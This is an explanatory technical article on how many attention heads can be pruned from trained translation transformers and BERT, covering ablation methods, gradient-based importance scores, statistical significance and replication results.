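# Early findings that most attention heads in translation and BERT models can be pruned

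## What is an attention head, and how is one switched off?

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps one vector of numbers for each token and updates those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. A step called attention passes information between tokens. Each layer runs several copies of this step in parallel, and each copy, called an attention head, has its own learned weights.

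In 2019 several research teams switched off some of the heads in trained transformers and found that the models often did nearly as well as before. People have since cited this work for three claims: that most heads can be removed if only one is removed at a time, that many can be removed together, and that the heads left after heavy pruning are the ones with a recognisable function. These claims need different evidence, and telling them apart requires knowing what a head computes and how the experimenters "removed" one.

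### What a head computes

Suppose a sentence has $n$ tokens and a layer receives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a row of $d$ numbers. In the smaller of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues built, $d$ is 512. A head has three learned matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, which turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. These are much shorter, 64 numbers each. To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

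$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW^Q)\cdot(x_jW^K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $z_i$ is the head's result for token $i$. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Each key has $d_k$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous token, it mostly copies information from that token, and its $W^V$ determines which information.

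With $h$ heads, the layer lays their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one more learned matrix, $W^O$. Eight heads of 64 numbers make 512 numbers again. This is the "concatenation" form in which most textbooks present attention, and it makes the heads look entangled. They are not. Multiplying a row vector by a matrix means multiplying each number in the vector by the matching row of the matrix and adding everything up. The first 64 numbers come from head 1 and only ever meet the first 64 rows of $W^O$. The next 64 come from head 2 and meet the next 64 rows. So one can cut $W^O$ into horizontal blocks, one per head, and write

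$$[\,z_i^1, \dots, z_i^h\,]\begin{pmatrix} W^O_1\\ \vdots \\ W^O_h\end{pmatrix} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{h} z_i^k\, W^O_k$$

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) used the sum form for its pruning experiments because it gives each head its own term. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) later explained the equivalence in detail and based a method of analysing transformers on it.

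A separate term is easy to delete, but that alone would not make deletion survivable. What helps is the residual connection: the layer adds the attention result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. In the original transformer the full step is

$$y_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{h} z_i^k\, W^O_k\Big)$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. Take out one head and $x_i$ still arrives, together with whatever the other heads contribute. Take out all of them and $x_i$ arrives alone, as Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) note in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. The next layer still gets a usable vector for every token, only without the information that attention would have brought in from elsewhere.

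The heads' outputs add together only within a single layer. After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward network (two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them), and heads in later layers compute their weights from the result. Removing two heads can therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. If two heads duplicate each other, removing either one may appear harmless, but removing both may do real damage. So even if many heads are each harmless to remove alone, removing them together may not be.

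### The models

A translation transformer has two halves. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Attention occurs in three places:

- Encoder self-attention, where source tokens exchange information with each other.
- Decoder self-attention, where each token of the translation draws on itself and the tokens before it.
- Cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. Papers also call this encoder-decoder or decoder-encoder attention.

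The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through cross-attention. If every cross-attention head is switched off, the residual connection cannot supply that information.

Vaswani and colleagues described two sizes of transformer. Transformer-base has 6 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with 8 heads in each attention layer. That makes 48 heads for each of the three kinds of attention, or 144 in all. Transformer-big has as many layers but uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and 16 heads per attention layer, which makes 96 heads of each kind and 288 in all. Voita and colleagues trained the base size to translate English into Russian, German and French. Michel and colleagues used a ready-made big model that translates English into French.

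The other model in these experiments is BERT, a system for analysing text which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. It is an encoder without a decoder, so it has self-attention only, and every token can draw on tokens to both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, again 144, with vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Training runs in two stages. During pre-training the model learns from books and Wikipedia by predicting words that the trainers have hidden, and by judging whether one passage really follows another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a particular task, with one small output layer added. (Hiding words is also known as masking. It has nothing to do with masking a head.)

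The models differ in width, but each head has 64 dimensions in all of them (512/8, 1,024/16 and 768/12). In transformer-base, one head has about 131,000 weights, and the 144 heads together have about 19 million of the model's 65 million. Removing most of the heads therefore leaves most of the parameters in place.

### BLEU and GLUE

For translation, "little loss" meant a small drop in BLEU score. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations, mostly because people split the reference text into tokens differently. So it makes sense to compare a pruned model's score with that of the unpruned version, but not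 with a score from a different paper.

The 2019 pruning results for translation are in BLEU, so interpreting them requires knowing how large a BLEU drop a reader would notice. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU gaps with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. On its fitted curve, a gap of 0.27 points agrees with the human ranking no more often than chance, a gap of 1.06 agrees 65% of the time, and a gap of 2.34 agrees 80% of the time. When the two systems were versions of the same system, a gap of 2 points matched the human ranking about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. A pruned model and its parent should be closer to two versions of the same system, though the study looked at systems that someone had tried to improve, not at damaged ones. Translation researchers have since largely moved to learned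 metrics, which agree better with human judges, according to *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025).

Researchers measured BERT's performance on GLUE, a set of nine English sentence-understanding tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Five of these tasks matter most here. The scores are those Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | BERT-base |
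|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 84.6 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 93.5 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 88.9 (F1) |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another, yes or no? | 2,500 | 66.4 |

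All scores are accuracies in percent except the one for MRPC, which is an F1 score. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. The last two rows need careful reading. A model that always answers "yes" on MRPC would be right 68% of the time, because that share of the pairs are paraphrases. On RTE, guessing gets about half the answers right and BERT-base gets 66.4%, so a damaged model can lose only about 16 points before it does no better than guessing.

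Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, an early language model. On a copying task where the model scores 99.5%, removing a head can noticeably lower the probability it assigns to the right word without changing its answers. Huang therefore tracks that probability instead of accuracy. The 2019 studies mostly did not, so removing a head may have affected the model even where they found no change in accuracy.

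### Three ways to disable a head

The plainest way is a mask. Michel and colleagues put a factor $\xi_k$, either 0 or 1, in front of each term of the sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{h} \xi_k\, z_i^k\, W^O_k$$

When every $\xi_k$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one $\xi_k$ to 0 replaces the corresponding head's output with zeros for all tokens. Researchers still use this method on current language models, for example in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026).

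Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used a milder method in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They left the head in place but replaced its attention weights, giving every token the same weight $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the input. The head then passes on a plain average of all the values. They said they did this to disable the learned pattern while maintaining the flow of information through the model. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies the same technique to models that process text from left to right, where each token averages over itself and the tokens before it.

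The third method is a gate, a number $g_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies each head's result at the same point in the formula as the mask. Voita and colleagues set the gate values through training, with a penalty (the L0 penalty) for every head still switched on. The gates end up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so at test time they work like a learned mask.

A small example shows how far apart zeroing and uniform attention can be. Take the three tokens "dogs chase cats" and one head. To keep the numbers short, let vectors have two entries, and let the values, already multiplied by the head's block of $W^O$, be (6, 0) for "dogs", (0, 3) for "chase" and (3, 3) for "cats". When the head updates "cats", suppose its scores for the three tokens are 2.08, 0 and 0. Exponentiating gives 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the head's output is

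$$0.8\,(6,0) + 0.1\,(0,3) + 0.1\,(3,3) = (5.1,\ 0.6)$$

When it updates "chase", suppose the weights are nearly even: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The output is then (3.3, 1.8).

| | Output for "cats" | Output for "chase" |
|---|---|---|
| Head untouched | (5.1, 0.6) | (3.3, 1.8) |
| Uniform attention | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Zeroed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the residual connection and the other heads together supply (1, 1) for "cats", the total before rescaling is (6.1, 1.6) with the head intact, (4, 3) with uniform attention and (1, 1) with the head zeroed. For "chase", uniform attention changes almost nothing, because the head was already close to averaging, whereas zeroing removes its whole contribution. The uniform test of Kovaleva and colleagues shows only whether the model needs the learned pattern of attention, so a head that always spreads its attention widely would appear dispensable in that test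 but might still prove necessary in the zeroing test of Michel and colleagues.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a head gives the rest of the model input unlike anything it met in training. A head's output usually has an average value that hardly depends on the sentence, and later layers were trained with it present. Zeroing removes this constant part along with the part that varies. Later researchers often substitute the head's average output over many texts (mean ablation), its output on some other text (resample ablation), or, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes, the constant that does least harm. The choice may not matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, lowered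 the score by 40.6 points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs. It is less clear how the two methods compare on heads with weak effects. But zeroing is likely to err by making heads look *more* important than they are, which can't easily explain a finding that many of them hardly matter.

The mask also has to be applied before the multiplication by $W^O$, which mixes the heads together. The formulas of Michel and colleagues and of Voita and colleagues both do this. Huang audited existing code that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the multiplication. Every number in that output is a mixture of all heads, so the code did not remove a head. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of correct masking, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

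### Testing at once, or after more training

Michel et al. and Kovaleva et al. switched heads off in trained models and tested the models without further training. The BERT models had already been fine-tuned on the task. If the score holds up, the model as it stands can do without that head on that test.

Voita and colleagues also started from a trained model, but they kept training it while the gates closed, so the remaining weights could adjust. A good score therefore supports a different conclusion, that a model with few heads can perform well if it starts from the weights of a model that had many. The removed heads may have had useful functions that other parts of the model took over. In one set of experiments, Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of removed encoder heads, but the rest of the encoder could still compensate. Both procedures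 are called pruning, so a percentage of "prunable" heads is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure was used.

Training a small model from scratch with few heads is different from switching off heads in a trained model, but it was the experiment that had shaped expectations. Vaswani and colleagues had trained versions of transformer-base with different numbers of heads, making the heads narrower as their number grew to keep computation constant. On English to German, one head of width 512 scored 24.9 BLEU, four heads 25.5, eight heads 25.8, sixteen also 25.8, and thirty-two 25.4. They attributed the single head's lower score to its having to average over everything it attends to, while several heads can draw different information from different positions.

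One would therefore expect removing heads to hurt performance, and by more than the 0.9-point drop in the 2017 comparison suggests. That comparison used a single wide head, whereas cutting a trained layer from eight heads to one leaves a narrow head of width 64, with an eighth of the layer's attention weights, in a network trained with all eight. Michel and colleagues called it surprising that many layers can be cut this way with little harm.

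The two results don't contradict each other, since a model can need many heads to learn well and fewer once it has learned. The 2017 gap was also modest. By the averages of Kocmi and colleagues, a lead of 0.9 BLEU matches human preference only a little over 60% of the time. The gap also turned out to depend on the shape of the network. *Multi-head or Single-head?* (2021) reports that a transformer with one head per layer but 48 layers in each half scored 28.40 BLEU on English to German, against 27.90 for the usual 6 layers of 8 heads with almost the same number of parameters. The deeper model needed a special method to keep training stable.

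## How many heads can a trained model lose with no further training?

Michel and colleagues first switched off one head, or all the heads but one in a single layer, measured the result, and restored the model before the next trial. Then they removed heads from across the whole model without restoring them. The paper is best known for the first experiment, but in the second, the model could lose only a much smaller share of its heads.

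The English-to-French transformer-big scored 36.05 BLEU with all its heads on newstest2013, a public set of news sentences. The other model, BERT-base, was fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on the "matched" validation set, about 9,800 sentence pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data.

### Removing one head

Michel and colleagues masked the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads one at a time, and only 8 of the removals changed the BLEU score significantly (p < 0.01). Four lowered it by 0.31 to 0.53 points, and the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. Readers would hardly notice even the largest of these changes. Kocmi and colleagues' fitted curve suggests that when two systems differ by half a BLEU point, human judges prefer the higher-scoring one not much more often than chance.

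The significance test was paired bootstrap resampling. Koehn (2004) proposed it in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* because BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual formulas don't apply. The tester draws sentences from the real test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, in which some sentences appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then scores both versions of the model on the new set and repeats the process 1,000 times. If one version scores higher in at least 99% of the draws, the difference is significant at the 0.01 level.

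This test can detect very small differences when the two versions are nearly the same model. Most of their translations are alike, so an easy or hard sample of test sentences shifts both scores by about the same amount, which is how a change of 0.15 BLEU could be detected. By contrast, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that 2,000 test sentences give about a 75% chance of detecting a full BLEU point between two separately built systems. Given the test's sensitivity, the 88 encoder heads with no significant effect probably had tiny individual effects. With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one of the eight significant heads could be a fluke.

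Of the 96 removals, 71 raised the score, usually by less than a tenth of a point. All 96 comparisons share the same baseline, so if the full model scored slightly low on these sentences by chance, nearly every removal would look slightly beneficial. The increases therefore don't establish that most heads do harm.

Michel and colleagues also checked whether the same heads mattered on different text. For translation they used Reddit comments, and for BERT the "mismatched" half of the MNLI validation data, which comes from other genres. For both models, the effect of removing a head on one dataset correlated with its effect on the other at above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Michel and colleagues took this to suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important, which seems too strong for two datasets per task. A correlation of 0.5 means that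 one set of effects accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. However, most of the measured effects are so small that noise must make up much of them, and noise lowers a correlation.

### Leaving one head in a layer

If no single head matters much, a layer may need only one. To test this, Michel and colleagues removed all but one head from one attention layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result for each layer. The numbers below are changes in BLEU.

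| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| Cross-attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |

In 14 of the 18 layers, cutting sixteen heads to one lowered BLEU by less than a quarter of a point, if at all. But keeping only the best head in the last cross-attention layer reduced the score from 36.05 to about 22.5. Cutting any of the first three cross-attention layers to one head did not lower the score, so the need for several heads is concentrated near the end of the decoder, in the last layers that can draw on the source sentence.

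Choosing the best of sixteen candidate heads by their test-set scores is a problem because the winner will partly be the luckiest. A NeurIPS reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper raised this objection and also complained that the paper's "soundbite" came from cutting heads in one layer at a time. To check their results, the team picked the surviving head on one dataset and measured its performance on another (newstest2014 for translation) in the published version. With this check, half of the translation layers showed a significant change. The last cross-attention layer lost 18.89 points, the fifth lost 2.75 and the first encoder layer lost 1.96, while most of the other losses were well under a point. None of BERT's 12 layers showed a significant change, and in 9 of them the result was identical to the earlier one, presumably because the procedure had picked the same head.

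### How much can "not significant" hide?

Some of the accuracy losses behind the BERT result are not that small. Accuracy fell by 0.96 points when layer 9 was left with a single head, and by 0.72 points when layer 8 was. On 9,800 examples, 0.96 points is a net loss of about 94 correct answers.

For BERT, Michel and colleagues used a t-test, without specifying whether it was paired. Suppose it was not, so that it treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples. With accuracy around 84%, the standard error of the difference is

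$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16}{9800}} \approx 0.0052,$$

or 0.52 points. A drop of 0.96 is then 1.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. To reach p < 0.01, the drop would have to be about 1.35 points, or 132 answers. Such a test would have passed any layer that lost less than that.

But the two versions of BERT answered the same questions, and a paired test makes use of that. Card and colleagues describe the standard one for classifiers, McNemar's test. It ignores the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the full model gets right and $c$ the number that only the trimmed model gets right, the test statistic is

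$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 6.63 is significant at the 0.01 level. Here $b-c$ is 94. If the two versions differ on 500 questions (297 lost and 203 gained), the statistic is 17.7, far beyond the threshold. The drop would escape detection only if they differed on more than about 1,330 questions, 13.6% of the set. That would be a lot of churn for a model that has lost 11 heads out of 144.

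So the drop in layer 9 was very probably real. It is also small, and it does not undermine the observation that a layer of BERT can nearly always get by with one head. But the phrase "no significant change in 100% of layers" overstates what the test could show. The problem is worse for some of the other tasks Michel and colleagues later tested BERT on. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best 2020 models that each GLUE test set could reliably detect, at the looser 0.05 level. It was 0.67 points for matched MNLI, 1.02 for SST-2 and 1.62 for MRPC.

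### Why small effects do not add up

These results all come from removing heads from one place at a time. Although 88 of the 96 heads make no measurable difference individually, that doesn't mean all 88 can be deleted together, because the effects are not additive. The 96 single-head changes sum to a gain of 2.56 BLEU, so if they were additive, deleting every self-attention head in the encoder would raise the model's score to 38.6. Instead, the score falls to about 30 by the time four fifths of those heads are gone.

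Even within one layer, adding up the effects of removing each head alone underestimates the effect of removing many together. In the first encoder layer, the individual changes for the 16 heads total −0.40 BLEU, so if the effects added up, removing any 15 would lower the score by at most about half a point. Removing 15 actually lowered it by at least 1.31 points.

A toy case with two duplicate heads shows how this happens. Say a model must choose between two answers, and heads A and B both supply the same piece of evidence for the right one. Let $a$ and $b$ be their mask values, 1 for on and 0 for off, and let the right answer lead the wrong one by a score of

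$$s = 4a + 4b - 2.$$

The model turns $s$ into a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training reduces the loss, $-\ln p$.

| Heads on | Lead $s$ | Probability of right answer | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | right |
| A only, or B only | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | right |
| neither | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | wrong |

Removing either head A or head B alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both turns a right answer into a wrong one. The loss is more informative than accuracy because it rises slightly, by about 0.12, when one head is removed. Doubling that gives about 0.25, but removing both heads raises the loss by 2.12.

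One head can also cancel what another adds, in which case removing either one does damage but removing both does none. With 144 heads there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets, too many to test, so Michel and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which heads to remove first.

### The importance score

An obvious way to choose which heads to prune is to measure how much the model's performance drops when each one is removed, and start with those that matter least. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), a paper on image networks, calls this the "oracle" criterion and notes that it requires a separate run through a training dataset for every candidate. The translation transformer would need 288 runs plus one for the intact model, and the measurements would have to be repeated after each round of pruning to stay current.

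A derivative is much cheaper. Removing head $k$ means moving its mask variable $\xi_k$ from 1 to 0. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changed along a straight line, its slope at 1 would give the full effect of that move:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_k = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_k = 1) \;\approx\; -\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_k}\bigg|_{\xi_k=1}$$

The importance score is the average size of this slope over many examples $x$, ignoring its sign:

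$$I_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_k}\right|$$

Nobody has to add actual mask variables to the model to compute this. The mask affects the loss only through the product $\xi_k\, z_i^k W^O_k$, the vector that head $k$ adds to token $i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's summed attention output at that token, meaning how fast the loss changes as each number in the vector changes. By the chain rule,

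$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_k} = \sum_i \left(z_i^k W^O_k\right)\cdot g_i .$$

Every head in a layer shares the same $g_i$ because the heads' outputs are added together. A head scores high if its output vectors are large and point in directions to which the loss is sensitive, and low if either condition fails. Ordinary training already computes these gradients, so one forward and one backward pass per example is enough to score all the heads.

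In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) had already trimmed the least relevant units from small neural networks. They also estimated each unit's relevance from the derivative with respect to a multiplier on that unit.

Michel and colleagues called the absolute value crucial because, without it, a head's positive and negative effects on the loss can cancel out. A head that lowers the loss on half the examples and raises it by as much on the other half would average zero and look useless, although the model's answers depend on it. However, taking the absolute value also means that a head that does harm on every example scores just as high as one that does good.

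The straight-line assumption is the weaker point. In the toy case, with both heads on, the slope for head A is about 0.01 in size, but removing A raises the loss by 0.12, so the score is too low by a factor of twelve. The duplicate head makes the loss almost flat around the intact model, and the slope there doesn't reflect the steep rise further away. Once A is removed, the slope for B jumps to 0.48, nearly fifty times its earlier value.

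### The pruning loop

Using these scores, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute $I_k$ for every head on data kept apart from the test set. For BERT this was training data, and for translation the news test sets from 2009 to 2012.
2. Divide each score by the norm of its layer's scores (the square root of the sum of their squares).
3. Put the heads of all layers in one list, lowest score first.
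4. Mask the first 10% and test the model.
5. Mask the next 10%, test again, and continue until none are left.

Step 2 makes scores from different layers comparable, since gradients can be much larger in some layers than in others. It also discards information about how important each layer is as a whole. If the twelve heads of a BERT layer start with equal scores, each ends up with $1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.29, regardless of the layer's importance.

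The size of the steps also matters. A step of ten percent removes about 14 heads from BERT and 29 from the translation model. Two duplicate heads will both have low scores, so the same step is likely to remove both, even though removing one would make the other essential. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) describes the method as recomputing the scores after each step, but this protects the second copy only if it survives the step that removes the first.

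Michel and colleagues also tried a more direct ordering, ranking heads by the change in BLEU or accuracy when each was removed alone. It did worse than the gradient score. A second reviewer asked how that could be, since this ordering uses the same quantity that the curve reports. The paper doesn't explain it, but there are three plausible reasons. Most of the single-head changes in BLEU were within 0.15 of zero, so their order is largely noise. Accuracy and BLEU also miss changes in the model's confidence, which do affect the loss. And a ranking by signed changes starts with the heads whose removal seemed to help, though many of those gains were probably due to chance.

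### How far the loop got

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads with no noticeable drop in BLEU, and BERT could lose about 40% with no noticeable drop on MNLI, which is about 58 heads in each case. Performance fell sharply when more heads were removed. BERT could lose more on three other GLUE tasks, about 60% on SST-2 and about 50% on MRPC and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

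These limits are far below what the single removals suggest. Michel and colleagues write in their introduction that "the majority of heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance", which holds for both main experiments but not for the SST-2 result. They also write that neither model can be reduced to one head per layer without retraining or a substantial loss. Their abstract is less careful. It says that "a large proportion" of heads can be removed and that some layers need only one, which is accurate but easy to misremember. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, credits them with removing 70 to 90% of BERT's heads.

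The original paper plots its joint results as curves, so "noticeable" is a judgement by eye. Li and colleagues reran the method and published the numbers, so readers can see where accuracy begins to fall. They used the mismatched MNLI set, on which guessing gets about a third of the answers right. For comparison, they also froze BERT's weights and trained only an importance value for each head, for one pass through the data.

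| Heads left (of 144) | Share removed | Accuracy, gradient score | Accuracy, learned importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 8% | 84.38 | 84.15 |
| 96 | 33% | 84.24 | 83.27 |
| 84 | 42% | 83.50 | 83.37 |
| 72 | 50% | 82.47 | 82.95 |
| 60 | 58% | 81.74 | 79.69 |
| 48 | 67% | 79.26 | 79.10 |
| 36 | 75% | 70.82 | 76.08 |
| 24 | 83% | 47.54 | 70.72 |
| 12 | 92% | 40.59 | 56.29 |

The 40% figure for BERT is well supported. With 42% of the heads removed, accuracy was about a point lower than with 132 heads. Accuracy falls steeply only later, as the share of heads removed rises from two thirds to five sixths. How many heads BERT can lose therefore depends on whether the acceptable loss is one point or five.

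The translation result replicated less well. Li and colleagues used a small German-to-English model with 72 heads. When they pruned by the gradient score, the model scored 32.87 BLEU with 4 heads removed, 29.08 with 8, and 11.18 with 12, a sixth of the total. At 11.18, the translations were presumably useless. When they pruned by learned importance values instead, the model scored 32.21 with 12 heads removed and 31.58 with a third of the heads removed. Neither method changed the model's weights, so the difference came only from which heads were removed.

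It is not clear why the gradient score failed so badly here. Michel and colleagues removed up to 40% of the heads from a German-to-English model trained on the same data, and it kept 85 to 90% of its BLEU score, but their model had twice as many heads. Li and colleagues' printed formula also lacks the division by layer, and if their code left it out too, the loop might have emptied one important layer early. Either way, a curve like this gives only a lower limit on how many heads a model can lose, because a better choice of heads might allow more.

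Later work has found much better choices of which heads to remove, at least for some models. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze the weights of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1,200 heads, and trained only an on-off switch for each head. With 729 heads (61%) off, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16, where lower perplexity means better next-word prediction. Switching off 729 heads at random instead raised it to 146.82. Some frozen models can therefore lose most of their heads if the heads are chosen well enough.

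The switches were trained on text from the same collection as the test, so part of the gain may come from fitting the model to Wikipedia prose. Pruning also made the model much worse at reciting its training data, which perplexity doesn't measure. Given the first 16 tokens, it could complete 5,590 training passages word for word before pruning and only 315 afterwards. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro welcome this, since verbatim copying raises privacy and copyright problems. But it shows that the pruned heads were redundant on the benchmark but not for everything the model could do.

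*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) addresses the duplicate-head problem with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a head's effect over many different sets of other heads. In the toy case, turning on B corrects the model's answer if A is off and changes nothing if A is on. B's average contribution to accuracy is therefore one half, and so is A's, whereas single removals would give both of them zero. The value can also be negative, which marks a head as harmful. Held and Yang tested the method on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT with the same number of heads, which had been trained on the MNLI task in English. Removing the four heads it marked as harmful for English raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1%, while removing the four lowest heads by the gradient score gave 84.3%.

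The control result is more surprising. Removing four heads at random, under 3% of the total, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points to 81.5% on average over ten draws. This should not happen if most heads in XLM-R were dispensable in any combination.

Exact Shapley values would require too many evaluations to compute, so Held and Yang estimated them from random samples. Directly measuring the effect of each removal has also become more practical. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) prunes current language models by measuring perplexity without each candidate, removing a batch of the least useful ones, and measuring again. In many of these models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the smallest removable unit is the whole group.

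### Which kind of attention gives way first?

Michel and colleagues also ran the pruning loop on each of the translation model's three kinds of attention separately, leaving the other two intact. Performance collapsed soonest with cross-attention, once more than 60% of its 96 heads had been removed. The model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left, about 19 of 96, in either encoder or decoder self-attention.

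A score of 30 means the translations are usable, but human readers would almost certainly notice the 6-point drop from the intact model. So the self-attention layers degrade slowly under pruning, but that doesn't make them unnecessary. Cross-attention's sensitivity to pruning is consistent with the 13.56-point loss in its last layer, and with the fact that it is the decoder's only source of information about the sentence being translated. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained gates and weights together, with cross-attention heads making up most of those that survived.

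### Does the model get faster?

Masking a head saves no time, because the computer still calculates the head's output before multiplying it by zero. To measure speed, Michel and colleagues therefore deleted the weights of half of BERT's heads and counted how many MNLI examples the model could process per second on a graphics card of the time.

| Examples processed together | All heads | Half the heads | Gain |
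|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 114.0 | 134.0 | 17.5% |
| 64 | 124.7 | 146.6 | 17.5% |

The gain at batch size 1 is smaller than the variation between runs. Heads in a layer work in parallel, and with so little to do the card was probably spending most of its time on overheads that don't shrink when heads disappear. With large batches the card is busy, and less arithmetic means less time. (An earlier version of this comparison had a bug, which Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face uncovered when he reproduced the work.)

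Even a 17.5% speedup is modest for removing half of the heads. Each head in BERT-base has about 197,000 weights, so 72 of them hold 14 million of the model's 110 million. Removing half of the heads also lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 2 points in the rerun by Li and colleagues.

### Rescaling what is left

In the original experiments, the rest of the network had to cope as it was with the missing heads. It is possible to help it a little without any retraining. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed the query and key weights from the top layers of several language models and kept the value and output weights. Tokens in those layers no longer exchange information. Each one just passes its own vector $x_i$ through the remaining matrices, and the layer adds the result to the token, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$:

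$$x_i + \alpha\, x_i W^V W^O$$

The factor is there because attention normally averages over many tokens, and an average of different vectors tends to be shorter than the vectors themselves. Without the averaging, the layer's contribution can be too large. To set $\alpha$, Liu and Liu started at the top layer, tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, kept the value with the lowest perplexity, and moved down to the next layer.

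They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the attention pattern removed from 8 of its 32 layers, a quarter of all heads. On five tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the intact model averaged 43.08%. The pruned model averaged 3.40% with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and 31.10% with the searched values. The search gave the top layer an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and the other seven 0.2 or less. Three of those seven were exactly 0, which amounts to masking every head in the layer. Much of the improvement therefore came from scaling down the leftover output, which is close to what Michel and colleagues had done by setting it to zero.

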